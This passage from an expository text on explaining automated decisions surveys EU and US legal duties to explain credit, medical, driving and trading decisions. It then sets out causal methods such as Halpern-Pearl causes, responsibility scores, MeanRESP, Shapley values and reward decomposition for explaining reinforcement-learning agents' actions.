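| Patient or family | Why this drug rather than the usual one? Why did she die? | The action; the outcome |
| Clinician | Should I follow this advice for this patient? | The action and its expected effects |
| Passenger | Why did the car brake so hard? | The action |
| Safety driver | What is the car about to do, and must I take over? | The action, before it happens |
| Crash investigator | What would have prevented the collision? | The outcome |
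| Refused borrower | Why was I refused, and what would change the answer? | The action |
| Trader | Why did the agent sell so early, and what did that cost? | The action; the outcome |
| Engineer | Why does the policy keep making this mistake? | The training |
| Regulator | Does the policy break the rules or harm one group? | The pattern of actions; the training |

People who ask for explanations differ in how much time they have, as well as in what they ask. A crash investigator has months, but a safety driver, who sits in a test car to take over if it errs, has a second or two, so an explanation after the manoeuvre comes too late. Some people also need the answer to a different question from the one they ask. A clinician who asks why an agent recommends vasopressin usually wants to know whether to give it. The list of inputs in OVISS could not answer that.

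A few legal duties come close to requiring a causal account of what led to a decision and what would have changed it. Others require a list of the main factors, or only records from which an expert might later work out the causes.

### Automated decisions under the GDPR

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. Exceptions apply for contracts, explicit consent and specific laws. Where a contract or consent permits the decision, the person can still give their view, contest the result and ask for a human to step in. Article 15 entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in these decisions.

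Lawyers long disagreed about whether the GDPR's phrase "meaningful information about the logic involved" created a right to have an individual decision explained. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued in 2017 that the GDPR contained no such right. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that the phrase does create one.

A mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy. When she asked why, the agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. The score it sent her indicated very good credit standing, which didn't fit the refusal. An expert appointed by a Vienna court thought that CK should receive the formula, her value for each factor, and a list of scores from the six months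 before and after hers, so that she could check the agency's answer.

The Court of Justice of the European Union instead required the agency to explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to CK's data, concisely and intelligibly. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is enough, since most people could not understand either. The agency must still give an explanation if its system is complex. The judges suggested it might be enough to tell the person how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. A company that claims a trade secret must show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see. Austria's rule that trade secrets generally defeat the right of access is therefore incompatible with the GDPR.

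Of the duties described here, this one comes closest to requiring a causal account. The words "actually applied" rule out a plausible but false account of the system, and the suggested answer is a counterfactual explanation in the machine-learning sense. But the standard leaves a lot open. Suppose a lender tells a borrower that €300 more income a month would have led to approval. That may be true if nothing else changes, but if the extra income comes from a new job, the shorter time in that job could lower the score. An agent that adjusts credit limits over time raises a further difficulty, because its choice also depends on how heavily its reward penalises a default. "Procedure and principles" is probably broad enough to cover the reward, but the case concerned a credit score and the judges did not consider this point.

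The right also covers few of the people in the table. If a doctor reviews and approves the agent's dose, the decision is not solely automated. However, as Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains, the court held in 2023 that a credit score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter a contract. A patient could try the same argument against a hospital whose doctors accept nearly every recommendation, but it is unclear whether it would succeed. A passenger has an even weaker claim, because hard braking is rarely based on the passenger's personal data.

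Article 22 may change. The European Commission proposed new wording in November 2025 as part of a wider package, most of which had not become law by summer 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

### The AI Act and its postponed duties

The EU's AI Act sets extra requirements for "high-risk" systems. These include the uses listed in its Annex III, such as credit scoring and emergency triage, and certain products covered by safety law, such as medical devices. Article 13 requires providers to make a system transparent enough for the organisations that deploy it to interpret its output. Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that human overseers can interpret the output correctly, avoid relying on it too much, and override it. Both articles help the bank or hospital rather than the borrower or patient, and neither requires a causal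 explanation. Providers must also document, for regulators rather than the public, what the system is designed to optimise, which for a reinforcement learning agent should mean the reward.

None of these duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for products.

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a separate right to an explanation when a decision has legal or similarly significant effects that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The current text, in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, requires the deployer to explain the AI system's role and the "main elements of the decision taken". Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, this right applies even when a human made the final decision, but it requires less explanation than the Dun &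 Bradstreet ruling. A bank could probably comply by telling a borrower that a credit score weighed most heavily and that two missed payments had lowered it, without saying what would have changed the result.

Article 86 covers only the systems listed in Annex III, except those for critical infrastructure, which includes road traffic. A patient whose dose is set by a medical device and a passenger in a driverless car therefore have no claim to an explanation under it. A patient might have one if triage software placed them low in an emergency queue.

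It is also uncertain when the right begins. The Act's general starting date, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113*, is 2 August 2026, and the omnibus did not list Article 86 among the postponed provisions. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for deployers, therefore gives August 2026 as the start. But the omnibus did postpone the rules that classify a system as high-risk. It also exempts high-risk systems already on the market when those rules begin to apply, unless their design later changes significantly. Any credit-scoring system in use today would seem to qualify. On this reading, a refused borrower can't rely on Article 86 before December 2027, and perhaps not even then if the lender keeps an old system unchanged. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. Until a court rules on the date, the GDPR is the safer basis for a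 request.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

US federal law has no general right to have an automated decision explained, but it has for decades required lenders to give reasons when they refuse credit. The duty comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issues under the Act. Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, a lender generally has 30 days to notify an applicant of a refusal. The notice must contain the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. Citing "internal standards" or a failure to reach the qualifying score is not enough.

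The official commentary, the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, says that more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant. The reasons must be factors that the lender actually considered or scored, and the lender may not leave out a principal one. But the lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so the law does not require a causal account. For example, the lender may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence".

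Even a truthful list depends on a comparison. The commentary approves two ways of choosing the factors: find where the applicant fell furthest below people who only just passed, or furthest below all applicants. Here is an invented scorecard with a pass mark of 100:

| Points scored | Length of residence | Income | Card balances | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused applicant | 10 | 30 | 20 | 60 |
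| Average of those who just passed | 30 | 35 | 35 | 100 |
| Average of all applicants | 25 | 50 | 45 | 120 |

Compared with people who just passed, the applicant lost the most points on length of residence (20) and card balances (15). Compared with all applicants, the biggest losses were on card balances (25) and income (20). A lender could lawfully give either pair of reasons, so here the lender chooses the foil. The first pair is probably more useful to the applicant, because it shows where people who barely passed did better.

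A neural network has no separate column of points for each factor, so a lender using one needs another way to find the principal reasons, such as feature attribution. In 2022 the CFPB told lenders in a circular that they may not use a complex algorithm if it prevents them from giving specific and accurate reasons. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists that circular, and a later one on sample forms, as withdrawn on 12 May 2025. According to NCLC's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), the bureau withdrew 67 documents at once and did not question the content of any of them. Regulation B still requires specific reasons, so the withdrawal does not excuse a lender whose network cannot supply them. The bureau amended the regulation in April 2026, but the three main changes described in Steptoe's *CFPB finalizes rule narrowing fair lending regulations*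 concern discrimination, not the notice of reasons.

The duty covers unfavourable changes to an existing account as well as refusals, so a lender whose agent cuts one customer's credit limit will usually owe that customer an explanation. But refusing to raise a limit counts only if the customer applied for the increase. The cautious lender in the previous section, who stopped offering increases in one area, would owe customers there no explanation, and they might never learn that others had received an offer.

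### Clinical software that a doctor can check

In the United States, explaining its recommendations can help medical software avoid regulation as a device. A 2016 law excludes some programs that advise clinicians from the definition of a medical device, and the Food and Drug Administration's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is the current guidance on which ones. Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026) reproduces the four conditions for exclusion. The software must not analyse medical images, signals or patterns of signals. It must work with medical information, and it must support a clinician's decision rather than direct it. It must also be intended to let the clinician independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they need not rely primarily on the software.

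According to the law firm Frier Levitt, the FDA recommends explaining the "basis" for the software's recommendations by identifying its intended use, patient population and required inputs, and by describing in plain language how its developers built and validated the algorithm. This information helps a doctor judge whether the tool suits a patient, but it may not explain why an agent recommended vasopressin now rather than an hour later.

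Many dosing agents would probably count as devices. Under the guidance, a single laboratory glucose result is medical information, but the readings of a continuous glucose monitor are a pattern, so an insulin agent that uses those readings is a device. According to the National Law Review, the FDA now also considers how urgent the decision is and how automated the software is when judging whether a clinician can really review the basis for a recommendation. Urgency would count against any agent for septic shock. If the software is a device, the FDA mainly considers whether it is safe and effective, which may protect patients better than an explanation would but gives them no right to one.

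### Records for crashes and trades

The rules for vehicles mostly require cars to record data. New cars in the EU must carry an event data recorder, which stores readings such as speed and braking from just before, during and just after a collision. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping, requires a second kind of record, showing when the system was switched on or off, prompted the driver to take over, or began an emergency manoeuvre.

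These records can show who or what was driving, which often matters most for liability. They can also show that the car braked 0.8 seconds before impact, but not why it didn't brake earlier. To explain that, an investigator would need to know what the planner had detected and which alternatives it had evaluated, and neither rule requires the car to store this.

Under MiFID II, the EU directive that covers algorithmic trading, a regulator can ask a firm to describe its trading strategies, limits and risk controls. High-frequency traders must keep time-ordered records of all their orders, including cancelled ones. Reports of completed transactions identify the algorithm responsible. Clients can also ask a broker to show that it followed its execution policy.

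A regulator can use this material to reconstruct, to a fraction of a second, what an agent did, but not why it did it. Even the description of the strategy may be less informative for reinforcement learning than for older software, because the firm may know a learned strategy only from watching the agent trade.

### Whether a lawful explanation helps

Critics doubt that rights of this kind help the people who hold them much. Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale warned in 2017 of a "transparency fallacy", in which the law leaves individuals to police algorithms without the time or expertise to do it. AlgoSoc's *On the relative importance of the AI Act right to explanation* (2024) welcomes Article 86 but questions its practical impact. For example, a borrower who reads "length of residence" in the American notice has received a lawful reason but has not learned how long would have been enough or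 whether anything else would have made up for it.

Counterfactuals do not remove the problem. Solon Barocas, Andrew Selbst and Manish Raghavan pointed out in 2020 that counterfactuals and lists of principal reasons both depend on which features the lender chooses to mention. The Vienna court raised a more basic objection, that a company can give people a false explanation if they can't check it. In CK's case, an Austrian court found in October 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet had not explained its assessment properly, and more than five years later judges were still deciding what it had to tell her.

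The law now judges an explanation by whether people can use it. The Court of Justice of the European Union derived the right to an explanation from the person's ability to contest the decision, so a technically complete explanation that nobody can use is unlawful. The Court also gave regulators and courts a way to examine information that a company wants to keep secret. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that explanations under Article 86 should meet the same test. Even a bare list of reasons can be useful. For example, an applicant who is told that the reason was unpaid debts, but who has none, knows which record to dispute.

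This reply works well for mistakes about the person but poorly for mistakes in the policy. An agent that learned from confounded records to withhold a useful drug could give every patient a true and intelligible account of its choice, yet no patient could detect the fault from their own case. Finding it would require examining the training data, the reward and the results for many patients. In Europe that job falls mainly to regulators, who cannot rely on the AI Act's documentation duties for medical devices until August 2028.

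## Which features of the situation caused the action

Anyone who can run a trained agent's policy can test whether an action depended on a particular state factor by changing that factor, leaving the others as they were, and seeing whether the policy still gives the same action. An engineer can rerun a past decision this way as often as necessary, whereas a doctor can't treat yesterday's patient again under different conditions. An American credit refusal notice lists the factors that the lender scored, but it doesn't show that changing them would have changed the decision.

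This simple check, which lawyers call the but-for test, fails when either of two reasons would be enough to produce the action. Suppose a car's policy is to brake if there is an obstacle or a red light, and both are present. The car would still brake if only one of them were removed, so neither counts as a cause under the test, even though the car would have driven on if both had been absent.

### Weak causes and actual causes

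Halpern and Pearl's solution, in *Causes and Explanations*, is to let the tester change other facts as well, subject to a restriction. Let $\varphi$ be the event to explain (the car brakes), $X$ the variable or variables under test, $x$ their actual values, and $u$ the background factors. Then $X = x$ is a weak cause of $\varphi$ if two conditions hold:

1. $X = x$ and $\varphi$ are both true in situation $u$.
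2. There are other variables $W$, values $w$ for them, and alternative values $x'$ for $X$ such that, in situation $u$:
   - (A) $\varphi$ is false under $do(X = x', W = w)$;
   - (B) $\varphi$ is true under $do(X = x, W' = w', Z = z^*)$ for every subset $W'$ of $W$ and every set $Z$ of the remaining variables. Here $w'$ is the part of $w$ that concerns $W'$, and $z^*$ are the values that $Z$ actually had.

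The tester may change some other facts, provided the event still happens. If changing $X$ as well prevents the event, $X$ is a weak cause.

An actual cause is a weak cause that contains no smaller weak cause. Halpern and Pearl add this requirement because otherwise, if lighting a match caused a fire, the combination of lighting the match and sneezing would also count as a cause.

To test whether the obstacle caused the braking, let $W$ be the traffic light and change it to green. With a green light and no obstacle, the car drives on, which satisfies (A). With the obstacle in place, the car brakes whether the light is green or red, which satisfies (B). The obstacle is therefore a cause of the braking, and the same argument shows that the light is too.

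Part (B) is needed to exclude facts that have no influence. Suppose the car's radio was on. If the tester removes the obstacle, turns the light green and switches the radio off, the car drives on, so the radio passes (A). But the car would also have driven on with the radio still playing, so the radio fails (B).

### Responsibility

Both the obstacle and the light are causes, but neither was decisive. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, turn this into a score:

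$$\rho = \frac{1}{1 + |W|}$$

where $|W|$ is the number of variables in the smallest set $W$ that passes the test. One other fact (the light) must change before the obstacle makes a difference, so the obstacle has a responsibility of 1/2, and so does the light. If the policy were to brake only when both were present, removing either one would be enough to stop the braking. $W$ would then be empty, and each would have a responsibility of 1.

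Chockler and Halpern illustrate responsibility with an election. If a candidate wins 6–5, each of the six supporters has a responsibility of 1 for the victory. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other voters must switch sides before any one vote is critical, so each voter's responsibility is 1/6. The scores add up to 6 in the close election and to 2 for the car that needs both reasons, so they are not shares of a whole. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) warns that responsibility does not behave like a probability.

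Responsibility also depends on which alternatives the model allows. The same paper describes two voters who control blocks of eight and three votes, all cast for the winner. If the first voter must cast all eight votes together, the second can never affect the result. If the first can split them 4–4, the second voter's three votes decide the election, and the second voter has a responsibility of 1/2. A developer makes a similar choice when deciding whether a blood pressure factor can take two values or twenty. If the only values are "low" and "normal", the analysis cannot test the slightly lower pressure at which the agent would have acted differently.

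Calculating responsibility requires knowing the facts. When they are uncertain, one can average responsibility over the possibilities, and Chockler and Halpern call the result the degree of blame. *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (Chockler, 2016) gives the example of ten marksmen, only one of whom has a live bullet. That marksman has a responsibility of 1 for the death and the others have 0, but if none of them knows who had the bullet, each has a degree of blame of 1/10. A crash investigator with an incomplete log might face the same problem. If the log shows the obstacle but leaves a 60 per cent chance that the light was red, the obstacle's expected responsibility under the either-reason policy is $0.6 \times 1/2 + 0.4 \times 1 = 0.7$.

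### Two graphs of one decision

*Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making* (Nashed, Mahmud and colleagues, 2025) applies these definitions to an agent's policy. The event to explain is the statement $[\pi(s) = a]$, which is true if the policy takes action $a$ in state $s$. A question with a foil $a'$ uses two such statements, with $[\pi(s) = a]$ true and $[\pi(s) = a']$ false.

The first causal graph has three layers, in which state factors determine the state and the state determines the action. The reward, transition probabilities and discount factor belong to the background and stay fixed, as does the policy. This graph can be used to answer questions such as "would the car have braked if the light had been green?" It works for both good and bad policies because it only represents what the policy does in each state. The analysis is exact if the factors take a finite number of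 values.

The second graph keeps the state fixed and treats the rewards, transition probabilities and values as possible causes. Its arrows follow the Bellman equation. The rewards and transition probabilities of distant states determine the values of those states, which help to determine the values of nearer states, and so on back to the present action. Influence runs from the future to the present, which is possible because the graph describes a calculation rather than events in the world. Researchers can use this graph to answer questions such as "would the car have braked if the penalty for a collision were smaller?"

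The second graph is harder to analyse. Nashed and colleagues prove that it gives exact answers when the agent plans a fixed number of steps ahead. Without such a limit, the graph usually contains loops, because if the agent can go from one state to another and back, the value of each depends on the other. Their method then looks only a chosen number of steps ahead and keeps only the arrows that run from farther states to nearer ones, so its answers are approximate.

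A robot on a grid illustrates the first graph. Its state consists of its location, the time left before it breaks down, and whether its square is ordinary, hazardous or suitable for repairs. On a repair square the robot repairs itself, and the only cause is the type of square, with a score of 0.64. On an ordinary square nearby it moves up. The type of square is a cause (0.50), because on a repair square the robot would have stopped for repairs, and so is the robot's location (0.26). In a third case the robot is close to breaking down and moves left, because heading straight for another goal would end in a breakdown. Here the time left before a breakdown has the highest score (0.85), followed by location (0.68) and the type of square (0.60).

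In these examples a factor is a cause only if changing it can change the action. Some older methods use a different criterion. Elizalde and colleagues proposed in 2009 to rank state factors by how much a change in each would alter the value of the state. A patient's age could come top of such a ranking because older patients do worse on every treatment, even if the agent would choose the same drug at any age. (Participants in Nashed and colleagues' driving study also preferred the causal explanations to those of this method.)

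### How MeanRESP works

The robot's scores are not simple fractions such as 1/2 or 1/3 because they come from MeanRESP, the algorithm that Nashed and colleagues developed from an earlier method for classifiers. It calculates an average form of responsibility, as follows:

1. Choose a state factor, or a set of them, to test. Call it $X$.
2. Let $\beta$ be the number of other factors that may change, starting at 0.
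3. For every set $W$ of $\beta$ other factors, and every combination of values $w$, run the policy with $X$ unchanged and each subset of $W$ set to its new values. If the action ever changes, this combination fails part (B) and adds nothing to the score.
4. If the combination passes, also change $X$ to each of its alternative values. Every alternative that changes the action satisfies part (A) and adds $1/|D(X)|$ to a running total $\sigma$, where $|D(X)|$ is the number of values $X$ can take.
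5. After trying all $t$ combinations of this size, calculate $\rho = \sigma / (t(1 + \beta))$. If the score is positive, stop. Otherwise increase $\beta$ by 1 and repeat.

In the car example, each factor has two values. Under the either-reason policy, removing the obstacle alone does not change the action, so the score at $\beta = 0$ is zero. At $\beta = 1$ there are two combinations to try, a red light and a green one. Removing the obstacle changes the action only when the light is green, which adds 1/2 to the total, so the score is $0.5 / (2 \times 2) = 1/8$. If the policy needs both reasons, removing the obstacle alone changes the action, and the score is $0.5 / (1 \times 1) = 1/2$.

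Ordinary responsibility for these two policies was 1/2 and 1, so the order is the same but the gap is wider. MeanRESP accounts for how many of the possible changes make a difference, as well as how many facts must change. Nashed and colleagues prove that the exact version gives a positive score to all weak causes and nothing else.

Several details of the calculation are optional. One can add up the scores for all sizes of $W$ instead of stopping at the first success, which gives 1/8 and 5/8 for the two cars. Leaving out the division by $|D(X)|$ doubles all of these numbers. Nashed and colleagues find no reason from first principles to prefer one choice over another. A score of 0.64 therefore means little on its own, and scores from different versions can't be compared directly.

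### Exact answers, samples and running time

The exact algorithm has to try a very large number of combinations. If there are $n$ state factors with $d$ values each, testing a single factor can require

$$(1 + d)^{n-1}$$

combinations of $W$ and $w$, because each other factor is either left alone or set to one of $d$ values. With eight factors and two values each, that is 2,187. With twenty values each, it is about 1.8 billion, and many of these require the algorithm to run the policy on a long list of subsets.

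The sampled version draws $X$, $W$ and their values at random instead of trying them all. It can miss a cause but won't report a false one, because the score increases only when the algorithm has found a change that satisfies the definition. According to Nashed and colleagues, the chance of missing a cause with a true score of $\rho$ after $n$ samples is at most $(1 - \rho)^n$. With 100 samples, the bound is 0.6 per cent for a score of 0.05 and 37 per cent for a score of 0.01, so a short run will often miss weak causes.

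Getting the score right takes longer than detecting the cause. If $\hat\rho$ is the estimate and $k$ is the number of other factors, the error satisfies

$$P\left(|\hat\rho - \rho| \ge \sqrt{\epsilon\rho}\right) \le 2e^{-\epsilon n / 3k}$$

where $\epsilon$ sets the size of the error. With eight factors, this formula requires about 15,500 samples for 95 per cent confidence that the estimate of a score of 0.5 is within 0.05. That is a worst case, and in Nashed and colleagues' experiments the results changed little after about 2,000 samples.

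They timed both versions on a laptop using Lunar Lander, a simulation in which an agent fires engines to land a spacecraft. They varied the number of factors from two to eight and the number of values per factor from two to twenty. The exact version's running time rose steeply with both, while the sampled version remained practical. They tested only single factors, which favours the exact version, so the advantage of sampling is probably larger for sets of factors.

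However, the researchers counted the sampled version as finished once its scores had settled close to the exact ones. A hospital that uses sampling because the exact calculation is too slow will not have the exact scores, so it will not know when to stop. Nashed and colleagues leave designing a stopping rule as an open problem. Such a rule is harder to design because several factors may have nearly equal scores, so the scores can settle before their order does.

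Sampling usually finds the strongest causes first. In one example, with a 16-input classifier trained on US congressional voting records, ten samples were enough to find the top two causes in the right order. The third was in place after 50 samples, and all of the top five after 95. Miller argues that people want only one or two causes, and if so, a short run may be enough.

### When the policy is a neural network

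MeanRESP uses only the action the policy gives for each input, so it can test the state factors of a neural network policy, such as those used for Lunar Lander, without looking inside the network. Inputs such as speed and angle vary continuously, so the user must either divide them into a limited number of values or use the sampled version. The same reruns of the policy can also show whether the inputs highlighted by a saliency map affect the action.

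The second graph is largely unavailable for a network trained to estimate Q-values, because the network outputs only one number for each action. It has no separate collision penalty that one could reduce to see whether the car still brakes. Nashed and colleagues say that one could technically run the calculation on a network's internal numbers, but that this would be unlikely to produce anything a user could understand.

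The inputs must also mean something to people. If a driving policy works directly from camera images, MeanRESP could correctly identify a set of 300 pixels as the cause of the braking, but a passenger would learn little from this until someone established that those pixels showed a cyclist.

### How Shapley values differ

Shapley values are the usual way to score the inputs of a neural network. They come from a method by the economist Lloyd Shapley for dividing a payoff among players who cooperate. The players become the $n$ state factors, and the payoff becomes the policy's output:

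$$\text{Shapley}_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n - |S| - 1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

$N$ is the set of all factors, and $v(S)$ is the output when the factors in $S$ have their actual values and the others have baseline values. In effect, the formula adds the factors one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the change in output when factor $i$ is added.

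In the car example, braking counts as 1, not braking counts as 0, and the baseline is a clear road with a green light. Under the either-reason policy, whichever factor is added first raises the output from 0 to 1 and the other adds nothing, so each has a Shapley value of 1/2. If the policy needs both reasons, the first adds nothing and the second raises the output from 0 to 1, so each again has a value of 1/2. Shapley values must add up to the total change in output, so two factors with symmetrical roles always get half each. The values are therefore the same whether either reason was sufficient or both were needed, while responsibility differs between the two cases.

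The two methods are nevertheless closely related. If the sampled version of MeanRESP tries all sizes of $W$ equally often, its expected score is the average of

$$\frac{\varphi(x_p)}{1 + \beta}\,\bigl(\varphi(x_p) - \varphi(x_m)\bigr)$$

where $\varphi$ is 1 if the policy still gives the original action and 0 if it doesn't. In $x_p$ only the other factors have changed, and in $x_m$ the factor under test has changed too. Without the fraction at the front, this is a standard estimate of the Shapley value. The fraction removes cases in which changing the other factors was enough to change the action, and gives less weight to cases that are far from what happened.

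Nashed and colleagues conclude that a factor's Shapley value is always at least as large as its responsibility. This is true only if the factor's actual value never counts against the action. One counterexample is an agent that acts when two on-off sensors agree, in a case where both are on. If all readings are equally likely, each sensor has a Shapley value of 0.25 but an average responsibility of about 0.31. When one sensor is off, the other being on counts against the action, which lowers the second sensor's Shapley value but not its responsibility.

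### Factors that vary together

Both methods have trouble with state factors that depend on each other. Suppose that the traffic ahead stops exactly when the light is red, which is half the time, and that a car's policy responds only to the light. A Shapley method must fill in the factors it leaves out. If it uses the values that usually accompany the known factors, then knowing that the traffic has stopped predicts the car's action as well as knowing that the light is red. Each factor gets a value of 0.25, even though the policy ignores the traffic.

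If the method fills in each factor independently, the light gets a score of 0.5 and the traffic gets 0, which correctly describes the policy. MeanRESP also gives the traffic 0. But both calculations include situations that never occur, such as traffic flowing through a red light. In medicine, they might include a patient whose mean blood pressure falls while the systolic and diastolic pressures used to calculate it stay the same. A neural network will output an action for such a patient, but it was never trained on one, so the action may be arbitrary. A factor could then appear to be a cause because of how the network behaves in impossible states.

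MeanRESP partly solves this because it can test a set of factors together. For example, one could change all three blood pressures at once and keep them consistent. Nashed and colleagues criticise popular Shapley tools for scoring only single inputs, which misses the effect of changing several together. But someone must still decide which factors belong together, and the number of possible sets doubles with every extra factor.

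### When definitions name different causes

The definition of a weak cause given above is Halpern and Pearl's updated version, from 2005. Their original version, from 2001, was more permissive because it checked part (B) only with all of $W$ changed at once, and not for every subset of $W$. Suppose that a car brakes if the light is red, or if the road is wet and the car ahead is close. The light is red, the road is wet, and the car ahead is far away. Under the original version, the wet road is a weak cause of the braking, but under the updated version it is not.

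Under the original definition, the wet road was a cause of the braking. If the light were green and the other car were close, the car would brake on a wet road but not on a dry one. Two other facts had to change, so the wet road has a responsibility of 1/3. Under the updated definition, the wet road was not a cause, because turning the light green alone would have stopped the braking. Both definitions give the red light a responsibility of 1. "Because the road was wet" would be hard to defend to a passenger, so the updated definition seems better in this case.

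Halpern changed the definition again in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015), which requires the tester to hold other variables at their actual values. This changes the answer for the first car. The obstacle and the light are now a cause only as a pair, because changing one while the other stays as it was makes no difference. *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (2026) works through the same structure with a forest fire that either lightning or an arsonist could have started. The paper gives lightning and the arsonist a responsibility of 1/2 each, the same score as before, even though the cause is now the pair. If the fire had needed both, each would be a cause by itself.

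The modified definition separates cases where two features are both necessary from cases where either is enough, which Halpern regards as an advantage. *What caused what?* (2017) agrees that a definition should separate them but argues that this one does so the wrong way round. Its own method names the pair as the cause when both are necessary, and one or the other when either is enough.

Nashed and colleagues measured how often such differences matter in practice. They compared MeanRESP under the original and updated definitions with a Shapley method, using 60 states from each of four simulations: Lunar Lander, blackjack, a taxi carrying passengers, and a car on a highway. For each state, they listed each method's top causes, with longer lists for more complex simulations, and counted the causes that appeared on only one of two lists. This counts each replaced cause twice, so the table shows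 their averages divided by twice the list length, which is approximately the share of causes that differed.

| Simulation | Causes on list | Original and updated | Original and Shapley | Updated and Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 7 | 14% | 19% | 20% |
| Lunar Lander | 4 | 10% | 10% | 14% |
| Taxi | 2 | 13% | 7% | 15% |
| Blackjack | 1 | 14% | 18% | 4% |

Nashed and colleagues put the difference between the two versions of Halpern and Pearl's definition at roughly 10 to 20 per cent. In blackjack, the two versions named a different main cause in about one state in seven. The original definition's scores were sometimes closer to Shapley values than to the updated definition's scores. In Lunar Lander, for example, they had a correlation of 0.88 with the Shapley values and 0.74 with the updated definition's scores.

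Some of this disagreement may be noise, because the researchers used 1,000 samples for MeanRESP in this comparison but found that results could still change noticeably until about 2,000. There was no correct list to compare with, so the table can't show which method is best.

More samples would not resolve the disagreement, because the definitions differ on what counts as a cause. But under every definition, the first car would have braked for the obstacle alone or the light alone, and would have driven on without either. When only two or three factors are involved, an explanation can simply describe what the agent would have done in each case, which is more useful to a passenger than a score of 1/2.

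When dozens of factors are involved, someone has to choose a definition of cause, and they should choose it before seeing the results and publish the choice. Otherwise a company could try several definitions and report whichever one left out an embarrassing cause, much as an American lender can choose the comparison that determines the principal reasons it gives for denying credit. Reporting which causes appear under several definitions and which appear under only one would also help. The choice matters even more when people use the results to assign fault. In simulations with several agents, *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* found that different definitions led to qualitatively different attributions of responsibility.

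### A cause of the choice may not matter to the patient

Nashed and colleagues stress that their method cannot explain the outcome of an action. The first graph ends at the action, so it also cannot show whether the agent was right to use a factor.

Suppose a hospital puts its sickest patients in one ward, and an agent learns from the hospital's records to give higher doses there. MeanRESP could correctly report that the ward caused a patient's high dose, with a responsibility of 1, because the agent would have given less of the drug to the same patient with the same illness in a different ward. A doctor reading this explanation might notice that a ward is a strange reason for a dose, but would get no such warning from a medically plausible factor, like those on the OVISS list.

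## Which goals and expected effects caused the action

A doctor who learns that low blood pressure led an agent to give fluids may still ask what the fluids were meant to achieve. In *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making*, Baier, Keane and colleagues count this among the questions that feature attribution does not answer.

One way to explain an action by its goals is to trace its effects forward to the reward. Such an explanation includes a claim about the world, for example that fluids will raise this patient's blood pressure and so improve the chance of survival. It usually also includes a claim about the agent, that it gave the fluids for that reason, and this second claim is much harder to support.

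### Splitting the reward by goal

Developers often build a reward by adding up several terms, such as one for survival and one for avoiding invasive treatment. Reward decomposition keeps these terms separate. If $R = \sum_i r_i$, the Q-values under a given policy can be split in the same way:

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_i Q_i(s,a)$$

Zoe Juozapaitis and colleagues used this method in 2019 to explain why an agent preferred one action to another. The table applies it to the drug example from the background section, where giving the drug had a Q-value of 3.5 and waiting had 2.8. The split between survival and organ function is invented.

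| Goal | Give drug | Wait | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding an invasive drug | −1.0 | 1.0 | −2.0 |
| Survival | 3.3 | 1.2 | +2.1 |
| Organ function | 1.2 | 0.6 | +0.6 |
| Total | 3.5 | 2.8 | +0.7 |

A "minimal sufficient explanation" is the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages. Here survival is enough by itself, because its advantage of 2.1 is greater than the total disadvantage of 2.0. The explanation for choosing the drug rather than waiting is therefore that the expected gain in survival outweighs the burden of the drug.

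If the agent chooses by adding up these Q-values, the explanation is faithful, because it gives the values that determined the choice. But developers must train the agent to keep the values separate. Otherwise, someone has to estimate them afterwards for a policy that may never have calculated them. The table also doesn't show how the drug improves survival, and explaining that requires a causal model.

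### Following a graph from action to reward

Researchers in automated planning have long justified a step in a plan by linking it to the later steps that depend on it. Planning programs start with a model of what each action does. Many reinforcement learning agents are "model-free", meaning they learn a policy without such a model, so there are no links to report.

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2020) added a model for explanation. This action influence model is a structural causal model (SCM) in which every arrow is labelled with an action. A variable has a separate equation for each action that affects it. The main example was an agent that played the strategy game StarCraft II, with four actions and nine state variables. In its graph, the numbers of supply depots and barracks affect the size of the army only when the agent trains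 marines.

The method works as follows:

1. Experts draw the graph and label each arrow with an action.
2. While the agent trains, a program records every step and uses it to fit the equations for the action taken, usually by simple regression.
3. To explain an action, the program follows the arrows from that action until they end in rewards.
4. It shortens this chain to the first and last links. Because a reward is only a number, the explanation names the variables that lead directly to it.

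To answer "why not the other action?", the program simulates that action with the equations, builds a second chain, and reports the variables whose values differ between the two chains.

### A treatment example

Suppose experts have drawn this chain for an agent that treats septic shock:

fluids → blood volume → blood pressure → organ function → survival

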